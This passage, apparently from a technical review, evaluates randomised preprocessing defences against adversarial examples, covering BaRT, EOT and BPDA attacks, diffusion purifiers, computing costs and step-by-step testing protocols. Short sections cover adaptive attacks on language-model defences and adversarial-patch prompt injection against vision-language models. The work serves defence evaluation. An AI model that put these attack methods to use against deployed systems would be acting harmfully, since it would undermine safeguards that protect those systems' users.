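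With ten operations, the full BaRT, whose network was trained similarly, kept 36% top-1 accuracy under attack. The reduced version is easier to attack. It has fewer operations and always uses the same ones, varying only their order and settings, and its vote over 500 copies gives the attacker a steady function to optimise against. The result for the reduced version therefore can't show that the full BaRT fails in the same way. Sitawarin and colleagues' stronger attack addresses that question more directly.

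The loss is easiest to explain in the extreme case, where a classifier gives the same answer whichever transformations the defence draws. Any perturbation that fools the classifier without the defence then also fools it with the defence. Gao and colleagues describe a trade-off between robustness and invariance, and prove a version of it for inputs that are a single number.

In their example, two equally common classes are normally distributed around −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier predicts the class from the sign of the input. The defence adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ to each input. Developers can adapt the classifier to this shift by moving its threshold from 0 to 1. Its clean accuracy is then Φ(1/√(1 + σ²)), and its accuracy under attack is Φ((1 − ε)/√(1 + σ²)). The table uses σ = 1 and ε = 0.5.

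| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct inputs that survive the attack | All inputs that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, original threshold | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, adapted threshold | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Noise, adapted threshold, vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, which falls as the classifier adapts to the noise and then votes. The last column, which is robust accuracy in the usual sense, rises. The middle column makes the unadapted classifier look better because it leaves out every input the classifier already misclassifies because of the noise. The proof assumes that ε and σ are both 1, in which case exactly half of all inputs survive wherever the threshold lies, with or without a vote. The decline that the theorem proves therefore comes entirely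 from the rise in clean accuracy, the denominator of their measure.

Measured over all inputs, no version of the noise beats having no defence at this budget, so the noise looks worse than the theorem implies. Noise helps at a budget of 1.5, where 36.2% of inputs survive with the adapted threshold and 30.9% with no defence, but a classifier that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The example also can't test the moving-target argument, because its input is a single number and the attacker's best direction is the same for every draw. In an image, that direction can change from one draw to the next.

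The choice of measure doesn't affect the conclusion from the reduced BaRT experiment, because the attack succeeds on nearly every image and both measures are close to zero. The results are more mixed in a CIFAR-10 experiment in the appendix of *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, where the defence added Gaussian noise and the attacker aimed for a particular wrong label at a budget of 8/255.

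| Noise level | Clean accuracy before fine-tuning | Attack success before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 52.1% | 83.6% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 1.1% | 77.9% | 29.5% |
| 0.50 | 12.3% | 0.0% | 71.1% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 12.3% |

Before fine-tuning, the classifier was close to guessing among ten classes at the higher noise levels, so the attack's failure there does not show that the noise gave useful protection. Fine-tuning on the noise weakened the defence, but the classifier still resisted most targeted attacks at the three higher levels. Each increase in noise increased resistance somewhat but lowered clean accuracy.

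Gao and colleagues suggest choosing at random between independent ways of solving the task, such as using different kinds of sensor data or separate bands of a sound recording. An attacker would then have to defeat all of them, and the classifier could be accurate on each without becoming easier to attack.

### More noise and more resistance

Randomness had looked better in earlier experiments. In *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018), Sharad, Truong and colleagues added a random value to each pixel before applying the operations from feature squeezing. The method needs no retraining and only one pass through the classifier. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet, averaged over nine fixed attacks, with noise of up to 0.1 of the pixel range in either direction.

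| Operation | Attacked, no noise | Attacked, with noise | Clean, no noise | Clean, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 67.8 | 69.7 | 64.0 |
| Colour depth of 5 bits | 30.6 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 63.0 |
| Non-local means | 57.1 | 68.7 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| 2 × 2 median filter | 68.1 | 66.5 | 65.4 | 57.0 |
| 3 × 3 median filter | 67.2 | 62.0 | 62.1 | 52.5 |

Noise more than doubled accuracy with the weak 5-bit operation, but slightly lowered it with the median filters, which were already strong against these attacks. Noise alone did about as well as noise combined with any of the operations. Unpredictability can't explain the gains, because the attacker computed these images without considering any defence. A fixed noise pattern would probably have worked about as well.

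Sharad and colleagues then tried BPDA and EOT on 100 ImageNet images, with a random target label for each. When the defence only reduced the colour depth, the attack needed fewer than 20 steps to give the target label a probability of 0.8. When the defence added random noise first, the attack needed about 45 steps to reach 0.6 at a noise level of 0.1, and 140 at 0.2. It also had to make larger changes to the image. The attack still defeated every defence they tested, including random cropping. They concluded that randomness makes attacks "moderately harder", and suggest that this may be enough when an attacker has little time or can make only small changes.

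In these tests, a higher noise level altered the image more and made the result less predictable. Without a fixed-noise version for comparison, the experiment can't separate the two effects. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which describes attacks on a series of published defences, concludes that randomness rarely helps unless the defence has a principled reason for using it.

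### Fixing the seed

Lucas and colleagues made the missing comparison between fixed and random versions of the same defence, creating the fixed versions by resetting the seed before each prediction. They tested three defences on CIFAR-10 with PGD attacks. For randomised smoothing, the fixed and random versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies. A second defence adds noise and then adjusts the image to make it more likely under a model of natural images. Its fixed and random versions gave nearly identical results.

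The third was a purifier that adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Its robust accuracy was 67% with one seed, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% when fully random. Three seeds were enough to match the random version. Lucas and colleagues concluded that the protection came mainly from combining predictions or cleaning the image, and advised designers to avoid randomness where possible.

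Randomness contributed much more in a later test of diffusion purifiers. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) fixed the random draws and let the attacker compute gradients through them, which greatly reduced robust accuracy.

| Dataset and budget | Random draws | Random draws, attack with EOT | Fixed, known draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
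| ImageNet, 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

With a fixed seed, the purifier kept about three-quarters of its robust accuracy in the 2023 test, but only a third on CIFAR-10 in this one. The two teams used different attacks and purifier settings, and a better attack could lower any measured robust accuracy. The 67% figure may therefore be partly due to a weak attack.

Liu and Wei explain why averaging doesn't close the gap. EOT looks for a perturbation that works on average over many draws, while the defence classifies a single draw. The perturbation EOT found had a correlation of only 0.17 with the one computed for the actual draw, and perturbations computed for two different draws had a correlation of 0.08. These figures are direct evidence that the perturbation an attacker needs changes from draw to draw, at least for diffusion purifiers.

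Liu and Wei describe the extra accuracy as masked gradients and count accuracy as genuine robustness only when the attacker knows the random draws. That standard is sensible for judging how well the purifier cleans an image, but it assumes the attacker has information that a deployed system can keep secret. If the draws stay secret, as Carlini and colleagues allow, the relevant figure is the accuracy under the best attack. Liu and Wei cite two earlier evaluations of diffusion purifiers that measured this at about 46% on CIFAR-10.

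Randomness can help even when the attacker knows some of the random draws. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared a purifier that draws noise in both its noising and denoising stages with one that draws it only in the noising stage. When the attacker knew the noising-stage draws, the purifier that also drew noise while denoising kept a significant part of its robustness, while the other lost almost all of it. An attacker could learn the draws by discovering the seed or state of the random-number generator, so Sharad and colleagues recommend a cryptographic generator with an unpredictable key.

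The robustness of random defences for language models is similarly uncertain. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), an adaptive attack reduced most fixed defences to nearly 0% robustness, while defences that randomly mask or replace parts of the text still showed more than 60%. The paper calls the second figure a loose estimate, because the randomness probably made the attack miss many adversarial inputs, and recommends also checking such defences with mathematical guarantees.

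### Trying the same image again

A secret random draw protects less when the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If a random defence classifies an attacked image correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, it is right on all N attempts with probability pᴺ. With p = 0.95 and N = 20, that is about 36%. A fixed defence whose seed the designer chose at random gives the same answer every time, so if it has a 95% chance of being right once, it has a 95% chance of being right on all 20 attempts.

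For this, the attacker needs a way to see whether an attempt worked, but doesn't need gradients. Lucas and colleagues consider systems where attempts take little effort and carry little risk, and where a single error is enough for the attacker to succeed. They tested randomised smoothing by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouping the results into votes. The random version was less robust than the fixed one at every vote size they tried, including the 100 copies used in the original method.

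How much repeated attempts would lower BaRT's 36% accuracy under attack depends on how much its prediction for each image varies between random draws. If BaRT had a 36% chance of classifying each image correctly on every draw, it would classify only 13% of images correctly on both of two attempts, but if it always classified the same 36% correctly, repetition would make no difference. A tester can measure this variation by classifying each attacked image many times.

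Voting makes repeated attempts much less useful to an attacker. Suppose each transformed copy of an attacked image has an independent 70% chance of receiving the right label. A defence that uses one copy would almost never label all 20 of 20 attempts correctly, while a majority vote over 101 copies would do so more than 99.9% of the time. But the vote needs 101 passes through the classifier, and its results vary so little that the attacker can treat the defence as if it were deterministic.

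A defence can also make its random draw depend on the input, so that the same image always gets the same transformations. *ADS-C* (2026), which protects classifiers from being copied, does this to stop attackers from repeating a query and averaging out the random changes to the answers. An attacker could still get a new draw by slightly altering one pixel, so the system would also have to limit near-identical submissions. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) uses randomness only in training, where it runs graphics processors below their normal voltage to introduce random errors, and the finished classifier's predictions are deterministic.

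### Testing both versions

Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a fixed version. A designer could use the comparison to decide between them:

1. Fix the seed and leave everything else unchanged.
2. Attack the fixed version with full knowledge of its draws.
3. Attack the random version with many small steps, then with EOT, increasing the number of draws until the success rate stops rising.
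4. Submit each image from step 3 as many times as the real system would allow, and count it as a success for the attacker if any attempt works.
5. Choose the random version only if its robust accuracy is still higher after those attempts, or if the system needs the guarantee from randomised smoothing.

A fixed version also allows a check that doesn't use gradients. Lucas and colleagues choose between one and six directions around an image, test a grid of points along them, and run PGD within the same small space. They tested the defence that keeps only the largest activations. Of the images for which at least one of their search methods found an adversarial example, a single run of PGD succeeded on 63% and the grid on 95%. On an undefended network, the figures were 92% and 98%. The wider gap on the defended network indicates that the defence caused PGD to miss adversarial examples. With a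 random defence, the tester would have to classify every point on the grid many times to make the same check.

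## Counting the cost of each classified input

A preprocessing defence uses computation on every input, whether or not anyone has attacked it. If the defence makes n copies of an input, applies k operations to each and does everything in sequence, the time for one input is

n × (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ + M)

where t₁ to tₖ are the times the operations take and M is the time for one run of the model. For a random chain, each t is an average over the possible draws. A detector that compares predictions before and after the transformation also has to classify the original input, which adds another M.

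Running the copies in parallel on several processors can make latency, the wait for an answer, shorter than this total. But those processors can't work on other inputs in the meantime, so throughput, the number of inputs handled per second, doesn't improve.

Image filters often run on a computer's main processor, while the model runs on a graphics processor (GPU). The two can work at the same time on different images, so the slower one limits throughput. If the filters take 138 milliseconds (ms) per image and the model takes 5 ms, one core of the main processor prepares about seven images a second for a GPU that could classify 200. Keeping the GPU busy would take about 28 cores.

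An average can also hide slow cases, such as a random chain with several slow operations. *AESOP* (2026), which studies inputs designed to overload systems built from several neural networks, measures the overhead of noise and smoothing partly by 95th- and 99th-percentile latency.

### The 2024 timings

Liu and colleagues published times for three operations and for all three together. The table gives them in milliseconds per image.

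| Images | Colour reduction | JPEG | Swirl | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels wide | 0.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| ImageNet, 299 pixels wide | 13 | 80 | 46 | 138 |

The totals match the sums of the separate times to eight decimal places, so the team probably added the times up instead of timing the whole chain.

On ImageNet images, JPEG takes 58% of the total time and about six times as long as colour reduction. Yet Liu and colleagues write that the times of their 33 operations show "minimal variation". The remark makes more sense if it means that each operation takes about the same time on every run. When they timed the CIFAR-10 operations twice, no operation's time changed by more than 5%. Times also differ between operations in *NIC-RobustBench* (2025), a toolkit for testing neural image compression, where shuffling the colour channels takes 0.38 ms and a random rotation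 takes 4.21 ms.

None of the three timed operations is on the study's shortlist of strong ones, and colour reduction was among the weakest. Liu and colleagues conclude that their recommended triples require less computation than five random operations, but they report no timings for any of those triples.

### What the smoothing filters cost

In *SHIELD*, Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2018) timed the preprocessing of 50,000 ImageNet images on a desktop computer with four processor cores. JPEG took at most 107 seconds for the whole set, the median filter at least 14 times as long, and total variation denoising, the family that includes Chambolle's method, at least 22 times as long. The table converts these figures to times per image and adds accuracy under a fixed attack, a repeated form of FGSM with a budget of 4/255.

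| Operation | Time per image | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 40 | About 2 ms | 71.5% | 62.1% |
| Median filter, 3 × 3 | About 30 ms | 71.1% | 60.1% |
| Total variation denoising, weight 20 | About 47 ms | 71.9% | 61.9% |

The slower filters gave no better protection than JPEG in this test. Total variation methods are slow because they solve an optimisation problem for every input, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Raff and colleagues left some wavelet filters out of BaRT because the filters took too long to run.

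None of these studies timed the Wiener filter, which is in six of the ten recommended triples. In its usual form, it computes local averages of the pixel values and of their squares, then does a little arithmetic for each pixel, so it should take at least twice as long as a mean filter.

The number of operations is a poor guide to running time. On the 2018 desktop, a triple that includes the median filter and total variation denoising would take at least 36 times as long as JPEG. Five random operations could easily be faster than that triple if most were as quick as JPEG.

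Running time also depends on the code. JPEG took about 37 times as long in the 2024 study as on the older desktop, although the images were the same size. Das and colleagues used a fast image library and excluded shared overheads such as reading from disk, so the 2024 figure probably includes extra steps or slower code. With Intel's dedicated video hardware, JPEG compression ran up to 24 times faster still, which would bring it below 0.1 ms per image.

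### A longer chain or more copies

Classifying an extra copy of an input takes longer than applying an extra operation, but how much longer depends on the hardware. Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, ran small networks without a GPU. Colour reduction took 0.02 ms, Gaussian blur 0.15 ms and JPEG 0.74 ms, while MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones and similar devices, took 390 ms. Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, ran ResNet50 on a GPU in 5 ms per image, or 8 ms with JPEG. JPEG therefore added 0.2% to the running time in the first system and 60% in the second.

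The next table applies the formula to two cases. The middle column uses Mukta's times for the three filters and MobileNetV2. The right-hand column combines the 2024 ImageNet times with Räber's 5 ms for the model. In the row with six operations, each of the three operations runs twice.

| Arrangement | Fast filters, slow model | Slow filters, fast model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, 3 operations | 391 ms | 143 ms |
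| 1 copy, 6 operations | 392 ms | 281 ms |
| 2 copies, 3 operations each | 782 ms | 286 ms |
| 10 copies, 3 operations each | 3.9 s | 1.4 s |

Lengthening the chain adds almost no processing time when the model is slow, because the total then depends almost entirely on the number of copies. If the filters are slow, doubling the chain adds nearly as much time as doubling the copies.

The comparison between three strong operations and five random ones also depends on how many times each defence runs the model. Liu and colleagues use their triples to detect attacks, which takes two model runs, while BaRT with a single copy classifies the transformed image in one. The triple is therefore faster only if the two operations it omits take longer than a model run. With the average filter times from the middle column, it would save 0.6 ms of filtering and add 390 ms for the model. With those from the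 right-hand column, it would save 92 ms and add 5 ms.

Mukta and colleagues conclude that weak protection, rather than added computation, is the obstacle to preprocessing on small devices. On EfficientNetB0, another small network, none of their six defences corrected more than 0.6% of images attacked with FGSM. They suggest using the filters to detect attacks instead, and say the extra model run fits well within the time available on such devices. On MobileNetV2, however, the extra run would double the time per image to about 780 ms.

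Extra model runs can also bring little benefit. Das and colleagues retrained eight networks, each on images compressed at a different JPEG quality. Running every network on the image at all eight qualities and combining the predictions by vote took 64 model runs and gave 49.8% accuracy under a fixed FGSM attack at 8/255. Their defence, SHIELD, uses four of the networks and compresses each small block of the image at a random quality. It reached 48.6% with four model runs. Using sixteen times as many runs therefore raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points under attack and 1.8 points on clean images.

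### Costs paid once

Retraining those eight networks took a cluster of 12 GPUs, but a developer does this only once, however many images the system later classifies. Adversarial training is also done once and adds nothing to the time per input afterwards. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (2026) counts each adversarial training step as 27 ordinary model runs per image. By that count, one pass through ImageNet's 1.28 million training images takes as much computation as classifying about 35 million images.

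A defence that makes ten copies adds nine model runs per input, so its added computation would equal that of training after about 3.8 million inputs. That number would be higher if training took many passes through the data, as it normally does. Still, for a busy service, a defence that needs no training can eventually use more computation than one that does.

### Counting arithmetic instead of seconds

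Times depend on the computer and the code, so some researchers count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual calculations a program performs. The 2026 paper on bilateral filters puts the cost of one application to a colour image at about

32 × K² × H × W

where K is the width of the filter's window and H and W are the image's height and width. A five-pixel window on a 224-pixel image takes about 40 million FLOPs, or 0.04 GFLOPs (billions of FLOPs).

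*MOAT* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of count for a defence against attacks that slow a model down. A vision transformer divides an image into patches, and some versions save computation by dropping patches that seem unimportant. The attacker alters the image so that the model keeps them. MOAT randomly resizes the image by up to 10% in either direction, applies a 3 × 3 median filter and compresses the result as a JPEG at quality 75.

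Dropping patches reduces DeiT-Small's computation from 4.54 to 3.12 GFLOPs per image. The attack raises it to 3.98, and MOAT lowers it to 3.26. MOAT's three operations take 0.007 GFLOPs, whereas a defence that cleans the image with a diffusion model takes 594, which is 131 times as much as the full DeiT-Small. Using that defence makes no sense against an attack that adds only 0.86 GFLOPs.

MOAT's main drawback is lower accuracy on clean images, which falls from 83.5% to 76.5%. Goyal and colleagues did not test an attack designed to get past MOAT. They argue that randomness and JPEG's rounding would make one difficult, but attackers have been able to use EOT against randomness and BPDA against rounding since 2018.

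The figure of 0.007 GFLOPs also understates the running time. A median filter mostly sorts numbers, and JPEG compression spends time rounding and moving data. A count of floating-point calculations leaves out most of this work. By Goyal and colleagues' count, all three operations together add 0.15% to DeiT-Small's computation, but JPEG alone added 60% to the running time in Räber's GPU test.

### The attacker's bill

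An attacker who uses EOT applies the transformations once for every draw at every step. An attack with 40 steps and 40 draws per step, one of the settings used against BaRT, takes 1,600 passes. With the three operations timed in 2024, the transformations alone would take 1,600 × 0.138 seconds, or about 221 seconds, per image. The attacker also runs the model and computes a gradient on each pass.

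This is far longer than the defender takes to process one image, but still less than four minutes. The draws within a step are independent, so 40 processor cores could reduce the time to about six seconds. Faster code would also help. At the speed Das and colleagues measured, 1,600 rounds of JPEG compression take 3.4 seconds instead of 127. A defender who relies on slow filters to hold attackers back is slowed down on every input, while the attacker can write a faster version.

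NVIDIA reports that BaRT needs a few hundred milliseconds per image when it applies several operations, and that the attacker's computing time "grew disproportionately". At 300 ms per pass, 1,600 passes would take eight minutes. A longer chain slows each pass for both sides, so the attacker's computing time grows faster than the defender's only if the attacker also needs more steps or more draws. That may be true of BaRT, whose gradients become noisier as the chain grows. But NVIDIA's total of almost a year of machine time covers a whole study, so it can't confirm this.

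Even when an attack that takes a lot of computation fails, one that takes less may still succeed. Sitawarin and colleagues attacked their rebuilt BaRT in several ways, each with 40 steps and a budget of 16/255. When they used imitation networks like those in the original evaluation, which the attacker first has to train, the classifier still got 52% of images right. Accuracy fell to 36% when they used no imitation networks and computed gradients as if every transformation left the image unchanged. The attacks that Gao and colleagues ran without EOT, which also took little computation, are another example.

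The same can happen when testers use a standard set of attacks. *Less is more* examined AutoAttack, a widely used sequence of attacks, and found that shorter sequences often gave similar results with far less computation. The computing time behind a robustness figure is therefore a poor indicator of how close the test came to the best attack.

### When every copy needs a written answer

Each extra copy of an image takes much more computation with a vision-language model, which answers questions about images in text, than with a classifier. A classifier runs once per copy, but a vision-language model runs once for each word or part of a word it writes, and ten copies require ten complete answers.

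Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, accept this cost in a defence called SmoothVLM. It protects against adversarial patches, small areas of an image that the attacker can change freely to make the model write a chosen message. It works as follows:

1. Make several copies of the image and black out a random share of the pixels in each.
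2. Have the model write a full answer for each copy.
3. Use a second language model to judge whether each answer carries out the attacker's aim.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers that agree with it.

Fewer than 5% of the attacks succeeded with ten copies. Sun and colleagues compare their 10 to 20 runs per image with the 100,000 that standard randomised smoothing uses. They also report that the defence takes less than a minute, while the faster of their two attacks takes about 30 minutes on one GPU to prepare an image.

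That comparison favours the defender too much, because the defender has to run the check on every image, not just the ones that are attacked. At close to a minute each, checking 1,000 ordinary images would take almost 17 hours of computing. Running the copies in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

Sun and colleagues also argue that EOT would make their slower attack impractical because it would take at least ten times as long. That attack takes about half an hour, so a tenfold increase would bring it to about five hours on one GPU, which is feasible for many attackers. Their experiments are better evidence for the defence than this estimate, because attacks that used EOT and were designed with knowledge of the masking rarely succeeded.

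## Testing the defence against an attacker who knows it

A published robust accuracy can be far too high. Sitawarin and colleagues tuned a random defence to be as robust as possible. It kept 71% accuracy under the usual attack with EOT, but only 6% under their own attack.

### The order of the tests

A tester can avoid most such errors by starting with simple attacks and adding one difficulty at a time:

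1. State the perturbation budget and what the attacker knows. For a random defence, the attacker knows everything except the draws.
2. Run a fixed attack. A defence that fails here needs no further testing.
3. Run black-box attacks, including one that uses a substitute model trained on the defence's own answers.
4. Fix the random draws and attack the whole defence, using exact gradients wherever they exist. At a generous budget, the attack should succeed on nearly every image. If it doesn't, remove operations one at a time to find the cause.
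5. Restore the randomness gradually, starting with the operations' parameters, then their order, then the choice of operations.
6. Double the number of steps, then the number of draws per step, until accuracy stops falling.
7. Change the attack's loss function and optimiser, and repeat step 6.
8. Combine the results image by image, counting an image as lost if any attack beats it.

Counting an image as broken if any attack succeeds on it can change the result a great deal. If two attacks each succeed on 60% of the images but overlap on only 30%, at least one succeeds on 90%. With a random defence, the tester should classify each attacked image on many fresh draws, because one unlucky draw shouldn't count as a successful attack unless the system lets the attacker keep trying.

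### Signs of a false result

Some results are impossible or nearly impossible if the attack works properly. Carlini and colleagues recommend checking for the first five in the table, and the sixth comes from the BaRT tests described below.

| Warning sign | Why it suggests a weak attack |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | The longer attack could take the same step and continue |
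| A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate | The attacker may still use any smaller change |
| Accuracy stays above chance at a budget of 128/255 | The attacker could turn every image the same shade of grey |
| A black-box attack beats one with full access | An attacker with full access could run the black-box attack too |
| Random noise causes errors that the attack missed | The attack searches the same space with more information |
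| A crude gradient stand-in beats a carefully trained one | The trained one should be closer to the true gradient |

Testers should make these comparisons on individual images as well as on averages. For the noise check, Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random patterns per image. They also warn that an ineffective defence can pass every item on their checklist.

### BaRT against black-box attackers

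The evidence for BaRT is stronger against attackers who can't see inside the model. In *Beware the Black-Box*, the attacker sends training images to the defence, records its outputs and uses them to train a small substitute network. The attacker then attacks the substitute with the momentum iterative method (MIM), a repeated form of FGSM that carries part of each step over into the next.

The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last two columns differ in how much of the original training data the attacker has.

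| Operations | Clean | Attacker has 1% of the data | Attacker has all the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8 | 79.3 | 25.9 |
| 1 | 85.7 | 89.6 | 39.8 |
| 4 | 75.1 | 73.3 | 44.3 |
| 7 | 61.1 | 58.5 | 42.6 |
| 10 | 48.7 | 46.8 | 38.2 |

Accuracy under the weaker attack can exceed clean accuracy, apparently because the testers attacked only images that the classifier got right to begin with.

Against the stronger attacker, BaRT raises accuracy by 12 to 18 percentage points, and four operations do better than ten. The loss of clean accuracy often outweighs this gain. By the earlier formula, attacks of this kind must make up at least about a third of all inputs for one operation to raise overall accuracy, about half for four operations, and nearly 80% for ten. Against the weaker attacker, four or more operations lower accuracy more than the attack does.

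BaRT did better on Fashion-MNIST, where it was one of two defences out of nine to gain more than 25 points. Using six operations lowered clean accuracy by 15 points there, and using eight gave no more protection than using four or six. *Beware the Black-Box* concludes that designers need to choose the operations separately for each dataset.

The other successful defence on Fashion-MNIST, Buffer Zones, uses several networks, each with its own fixed, secret transformation, and flags any image on which they disagree. On CIFAR-10, eight such networks withstood about 93% of the stronger attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. The 93% counts flagged images as successes, and some of the researchers who reported it also designed the defence. Relying on secrecy is another weakness. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret only if the defender can easily replace it and the attacker can't extract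 it with queries, but replacing these transformations would mean retraining the networks.

The black-box attack on BaRT could have been stronger. The substitute model had only six main layers, and the attacker didn't train it on randomly transformed images, although BaRT's design is public. The study also didn't test attacks that rely on queries alone.

### Better gradients for BaRT

Sitawarin and colleagues ran PGD with EOT for 40 steps, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, against their rebuilt BaRT, which applied ten operations to each Imagenette image. They changed only how the attacker computed gradients. They also tested a version of BaRT without the operations that they had no exact gradient for. The table gives percentage accuracy.

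| Gradient used by the attacker | Full BaRT | Differentiable operations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Imitation networks, as in the original test | 52.3 | 65.3 |
| Identity (treats every operation as leaving the image unchanged) | 36.5 | 41.3 |
| Exact wherever available | 25.2 | 26.1 |

The original method was the weakest of the three. The team suggests four reasons:

- The networks could not move pixels far enough to imitate operations such as the random zoom.
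- Training may have stopped at a poor solution.
- The networks had learned from untransformed images, but in a chain they receive images that other operations have already altered.
- The attacker multiplies the gradients of all the operations together, so one bad imitation can spoil the whole chain.

The fourth problem gets worse as the chain gets longer. If each imitation's gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the true one, and the errors were independent, the gradient through a chain of ten would have a similarity of about 0.11.

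The training goal was also too loose. All the networks reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that allows a typical error of up to 0.1, or about 25/255, which is more than the attacker's budget. A network could therefore produce an image that looks like the transformed one without reproducing the changes that matter to an attack. The networks had also learned to match the operation's output, not its gradient.

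Removing the operations without exact gradients made almost no difference to accuracy under the best attack. Sitawarin and colleagues recommend building random defences only from differentiable operations, because the others make testing harder without clearly adding protection.

In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) kept BaRT's non-differentiable operations and attacked it on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to about 8/255. Their attack combined EOT with momentum. Using ten steps and ten draws per step, it reduced accuracy to 3.4% when BaRT applied one operation, 15.0% when it applied five and 43.5% when it applied ten, so longer chains resisted this attack better.

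These figures probably still overstate BaRT's robustness. The attack used only 100 gradients per image, and its formula applies the gradient at the transformed image directly to the original, which amounts to using the identity function as a stand-in for the transformations. The paper's comparison of attacks also includes lower figures of 8.2% for five operations and 23.2% for ten.

Rathbun and colleagues measured a clean accuracy of 92.5% with ten operations, compared with 48.7% in *Beware the Black-Box*. Their network had been pretrained on a much larger image collection, so how much accuracy BaRT loses on ordinary images depends heavily on the classifier.

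### Tuning a random defence

BaRT might have failed because its designers set its operations by eye. To test this, Sitawarin and colleagues searched for the most robust random defence they could build. They started with 33 differentiable operations, replacing the rounding in JPEG compression and colour reduction with a smooth approximation. Each operation had either an adjustable strength or an adjustable probability of being applied when drawn.

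They chose these values by Bayesian optimisation, a search method for when each trial takes a lot of computation. After each trial, the program updates a statistical model that predicts robust accuracy for untried settings and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then tries a setting that looks promising or whose result would most improve the model.

In each trial of this search, the team trained a network on a sample of the data and ran a 100-step attack on it using 200 images. A search ran for at most 160 trials and took about two days on two GPUs. The team searched several subsets of operations, dropped any operation whose strength or probability fell to zero, and searched again.

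The final Imagenette defence draws 14 operations from a pool of 18 and averages the class probabilities over 20 copies. The search and the 2024 ranking by Liu and colleagues both favoured the median filter and rejected the LAB and YUV colour shifts. But the search dropped the mean filter, one of the strongest operations in the 2024 ranking, and kept colour reduction, one of the weakest.

The team also repeated the search at different chain lengths on CIFAR-10, with all 33 operations available. Longer chains generally raised robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy. The team did not test pool size separately, so the move from 33 operations to 18 can't show how a larger pool affects robustness.

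The search measured accuracy on 200 images, so a result of 70% had a standard error of about three percentage points, which is too large to separate similar settings reliably. It also scored each setting with a short attack, so it may have favoured settings that slow an attack down over ones that make it fail.

### From 71% to 6%

The usual EOT attack lowered the tuned defence's accuracy on Imagenette from 89.0% to 70.8%. Sitawarin and colleagues suspected that the attack's gradients varied too much between random draws, so they changed four parts of it.

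**The loss.** The usual attack averages the cross-entropy loss over the draws. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on one draw, the gradient with respect to that label's score has a size of only 0.01. On a draw where the probability is 0.01, the size is 0.99. The attack therefore spends most of its effort on draws it has already beaten. The new loss averages the classifier's raw scores over the draws and takes

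max F_j − F_y

where F_y is the mean score of the correct class and the maximum runs over the wrong classes. Every draw now contributes with equal weight.

In a ResNet, each block adds its output to a copy of its input. The attack halves the gradient that flows through the block and leaves the gradient through the copy unchanged. This makes the gradients from different draws more alike.

The attack uses momentum, which adds part of the previous steps to the current one and so averages out noise over time. The right amount of momentum varies between defences, so the attack uses AggMo, an optimiser that keeps several running averages, each discounting older steps at a different rate, and moves by their mean.

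Within each step, all the draws apply the same operations in the same order, but their parameters still vary. This makes the gradient slightly biased but less noisy.

The table shows what these changes did to accuracy on Imagenette. All rows after the first use a fixed order within each step.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Usual EOT | 70.8% |
| Usual EOT with a fixed order within each step | 51.4% |
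| New loss and gradient, no momentum | 51% |
| New optimiser, old loss | 23% |
| All the changes | 6.3% |

The optimiser made the largest difference, but the full attack still needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy began to level off. With ten draws per step, that is over 10,000 gradients per image.

A tester who only added steps to the old attack would have missed all this. Going from 200 steps to 800 lowered accuracy only from 73.4% to 71.7%, and using 20 draws per step instead of 10 didn't help. A better attack brought accuracy more than 60 points lower, so a plateau shows only that the particular attack being used is near its limit.

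The AutoAttack sequence did even worse and left 85.5%. It normally stops attacking an image after a single error, but a random defence may make that error only because of an unlucky draw.

The 25% for the rebuilt BaRT may also be too high. That test used only 40 steps with the old loss and optimiser, because the team used its improved attack only on the tuned defence.

On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 8/255, the tuned defence kept 33.8% accuracy against the usual attack and 29.9% against the improved one. The improvements to the attack therefore mattered much less on this dataset, and the defence gave some protection against both attacks.

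### Adversarial training as a comparison

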